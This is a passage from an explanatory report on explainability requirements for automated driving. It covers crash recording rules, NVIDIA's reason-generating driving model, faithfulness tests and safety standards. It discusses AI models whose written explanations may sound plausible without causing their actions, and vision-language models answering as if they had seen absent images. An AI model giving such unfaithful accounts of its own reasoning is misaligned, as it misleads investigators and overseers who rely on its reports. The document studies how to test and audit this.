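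A manufacturer can comply with Regulation 157 without being able to explain a crash like the one in Tempe. If the Tempe car had recorded only the events that Regulation 157 requires, investigators would have learned that the system was active, that the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and that a collision followed, but not that the car had detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the collision.

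The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, on type approval for fully automated vehicles, sets its own requirements for recorded data and lists occurrences that must be reported once vehicles are in service. Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues note in *Tests and Audit Requirements* that none of the regulation's performance requirements mentions AI components. A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems was due for a vote in June 2026. UN regulations bind only the countries that apply them, so a manufacturer has to check which recording rules are in force in each market.

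### Driving models that write out their reasons

Uber's software had separate stages for detecting objects, predicting their paths and planning the car's own path. Many newer systems replace these stages with one network that computes a driving path from camera images. Such a network may have no object classes or predicted paths to log, so developers have looked for other ways to understand its behavior, such as training it to generate written explanations.

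*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA driving model that takes camera images and data on the car's recent movement, generates a short explanation, and then produces a path for about the next six seconds. For example, at a junction where every driver has to stop, the explanation cited the stop sign and oncoming traffic as reasons for stopping, and a black SUV and a white pickup as reasons for giving way.

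To write a training explanation, an annotator first marks possible causes, using only the two seconds of video before the driver's decision. The annotator then watches the next six seconds to see what the driver did, and writes a reason that links the decision to the marked causes. This order prevents the explanation from including events the driver could not yet have seen. People check about a tenth of the data, and models such as GPT-5 label the rest.

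After learning from these examples, the model practises on its own outputs and receives rewards for three qualities:

- Reasoning: another AI model scores the explanation from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the reference explanation.
- Consistency: a program checks whether the explanation and the path describe the same behaviour.
- Driving: a formula favours paths close to a human driver's and penalises collisions and jerky movement.

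To measure consistency, the program converts the path into simple movements such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left" and compares them with the intended behaviour it extracts from the text. The score is 1 if they match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or the program can't interpret the text. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that this stage of training improved consistency by 37%. An acceptance criterion should use the final rate instead, because rises from 50% to 68.5% and from 70% to 96% are both improvements of 37%.

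Training on reasons also seems to improve driving. On difficult scenes, the average gap between the recorded path and the best of six predicted paths was 0.87 metres, compared with 0.99 metres for a model that produced only paths. This measure is generous to both models, since a car can follow only one path. In simulations where it controlled the car, the model trained on reasons left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters, though the simulations covered only 75 scenarios.

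### Why a consistent reason may not be the cause

Suppose the model writes "slowing for the pedestrian on the right" and the path has the car slowing down. The consistency score is 1, even if the car slowed because the vehicle in front braked, since the program compares only the behaviour, not the reason.

The part of the network that draws the path receives the text but also has access to information from the images, so it can respond directly to the brake lights whatever the text contains. Rewarding consistency between the text and the path makes mismatches rarer, but it does not establish that the path depends on the text.

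The reasoning score measures plausibility. An explanation scores higher the more it resembles the reference, which is an annotator's view of why a human driver acted. The annotator may be wrong about the driver, and the model may have reached the same path in a different way, so a high score doesn't show how the model chose its path either.

Improved driving is stronger evidence that the reasons are useful, but learning to write about pedestrians could also make the network better at detecting them. This could improve the path even if the network didn't use the finished text.

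To find out what caused an action, testers have to change a possible cause and see whether the action changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut language models' written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

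In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie and colleagues (2025) asked 12 vision-language models questions about driving scenes, giving them clear images, degraded images or no image. Even without an image, the models often gave plausible answers based on general knowledge or hints in the question, so a reader could easily have believed that they had seen the road.

Neither experiment tested whether a car's path follows from its stated reason, but their methods could be combined to do so. At the junction, the tests might look like this:

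| Change | Expected result if the stated reasons are right |
|---|---|
| Remove the SUV and the pickup from the images | The car still stops at the sign but sets off sooner |
| Remove a parked car of similar size that the text doesn't mention | The path hardly changes |
| Keep the images but replace the text with "the junction is clear" | The path changes only if the network uses the text |

Testers have to choose scenes carefully, because an action can have more than one sufficient cause. If testers remove only the SUV, the car may still wait for the pickup, and that would not make the original explanation wrong. The same problem arises at a red light, where NVIDIA's annotators name the stopped car in front as the reason for stopping, rather than the light further ahead. If testers remove that car, a safe model should still stop for the light.

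The test with false text needs even more care. If a pedestrian is in the road and someone replaces the text with "the road is clear", a good car should stop anyway. A requirement that the path always follow the text would make the explanation more faithful and the car more dangerous. Developers can use this test to learn how the network works, but the pass mark should come from the scene:

> When the explanation names a road user as the reason for slowing or steering, removing that road user from the scene shall change the planned path more than removing a similar road user that the explanation does not name. This shall hold in at least 95% of scenes where nothing else would have been enough to cause the same slowing or steering.

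Fifty-nine independent scenes without a failure would support the claim at 95% confidence. The edited images have to look natural, as in the deletion tests for X-rays. The testers should run the version of the network that will control the car. NVIDIA's model is trained to output paths as a series of symbols, but a separate, faster component produces them during driving.

Written reasons should supplement the sensor data that investigators use. At Tempe, a model that gives written reasons might have logged "keeping speed, cyclist in the next lane" until shortly before the impact. That log entry would have matched the car's behaviour, but investigators could not have learned about the discarded positions from it.

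### What the road-vehicle standards ask

ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, covers harm from malfunctions. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) estimated how many of the standard's verification and testing methods still apply when a model can't be interpreted or has no specification. They gave double weight to methods the standard highly recommends and averaged the results over its four risk levels.

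| | Verification methods that apply | Testing methods that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model, no specification | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, but no interpretable model | 26% | 97% |

Losing interpretability hardly affects testing, but it rules out about three quarters of verification, which includes having people read through the software. Salay and Czarnecki argue that people can do this without a specification, since anyone can recognise bad logic in a pedestrian detector. A large driving network usually lacks both a complete specification and an interpretable structure, so it is harder to check than software that lacks only one of them.

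ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, as happened with Uber's software at Tempe. Engineers look for weaknesses in the design and for the conditions that turn them into hazards. Uber's software discarded past positions, which became hazardous when a person pushed a bicycle across the road. Régnier and colleagues, working from a draft of the standard, explain that engineers also have to define when the remaining risk is acceptable. This threshold limits risk and doesn't set a required level of understanding of the model, although explanations can help engineers find the weaknesses.

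ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, addresses explainability directly, but only in terms of outcomes, as Priyadershi et al. found. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists topics the case should cover, but sets no pass marks for performance on the road. None of these standards appears to give a figure for how well a driver, developer or investigator must understand a model, so the Daimler Truck engineers who struggled to make their requirements measurable would not have found one there.

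### The French recommendations for testing explainability

PRISSMA, a French research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, tried to turn general duties into requirements for approving automated road transport, such as driverless shuttles. Régnier and colleagues recommend that a system provide explanations during testing, and that the testers store them in case of a later accident. The storage period depends on how critical the function is. They also recommend that developers keep a log during design that can help explain the system's automatic decisions.

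Three of the project's detailed requirements bear directly on interpretability:

- Each AI component can log its outputs together with the inputs that led to them.
- The supplier documents how experts in the field can interpret the outputs, and justifies any function that helps them do so.
- If showing that a component is interpretable takes extra outputs, the supplier makes those outputs available to the testers.

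The last is the most useful, because without it a supplier could deliver a sealed component that the assessor has no way to test. In the junction tests above, it would let testers see the written reasons and the planned path. The project also warns against sensors that provide an AI's conclusions without the raw data, since such sensors may hide the condition that triggered an accident.

The logging requirement still leaves open how often components should record, how long the data should be kept, and whether all components need to log all the time. The Tempe log suggests recording about ten times a second, at least for detected objects.

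A supplier could easily satisfy the second requirement with a weak document. The requirement's example is an image in which marked pixels show how a network distinguished a dog from a cat, and the supplier could submit a few such images without measuring their fidelity. The term "fidelity" also needs care, because the project's glossary defines it as the agreement between repeated measurements, so an explanation that was wrong in the same way every time would score well.

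PRISSMA has a general rule that could fill the gap. Any quantitative performance indicator needs an acceptance threshold, and the assessor has to check that the threshold is relevant. To test its rules, the project proposes that experts submit deliberately poor metrics and data, which the assessment should reject. An assessor could do the same with explanations by submitting a fluent, sensible-sounding one that names the wrong road user.
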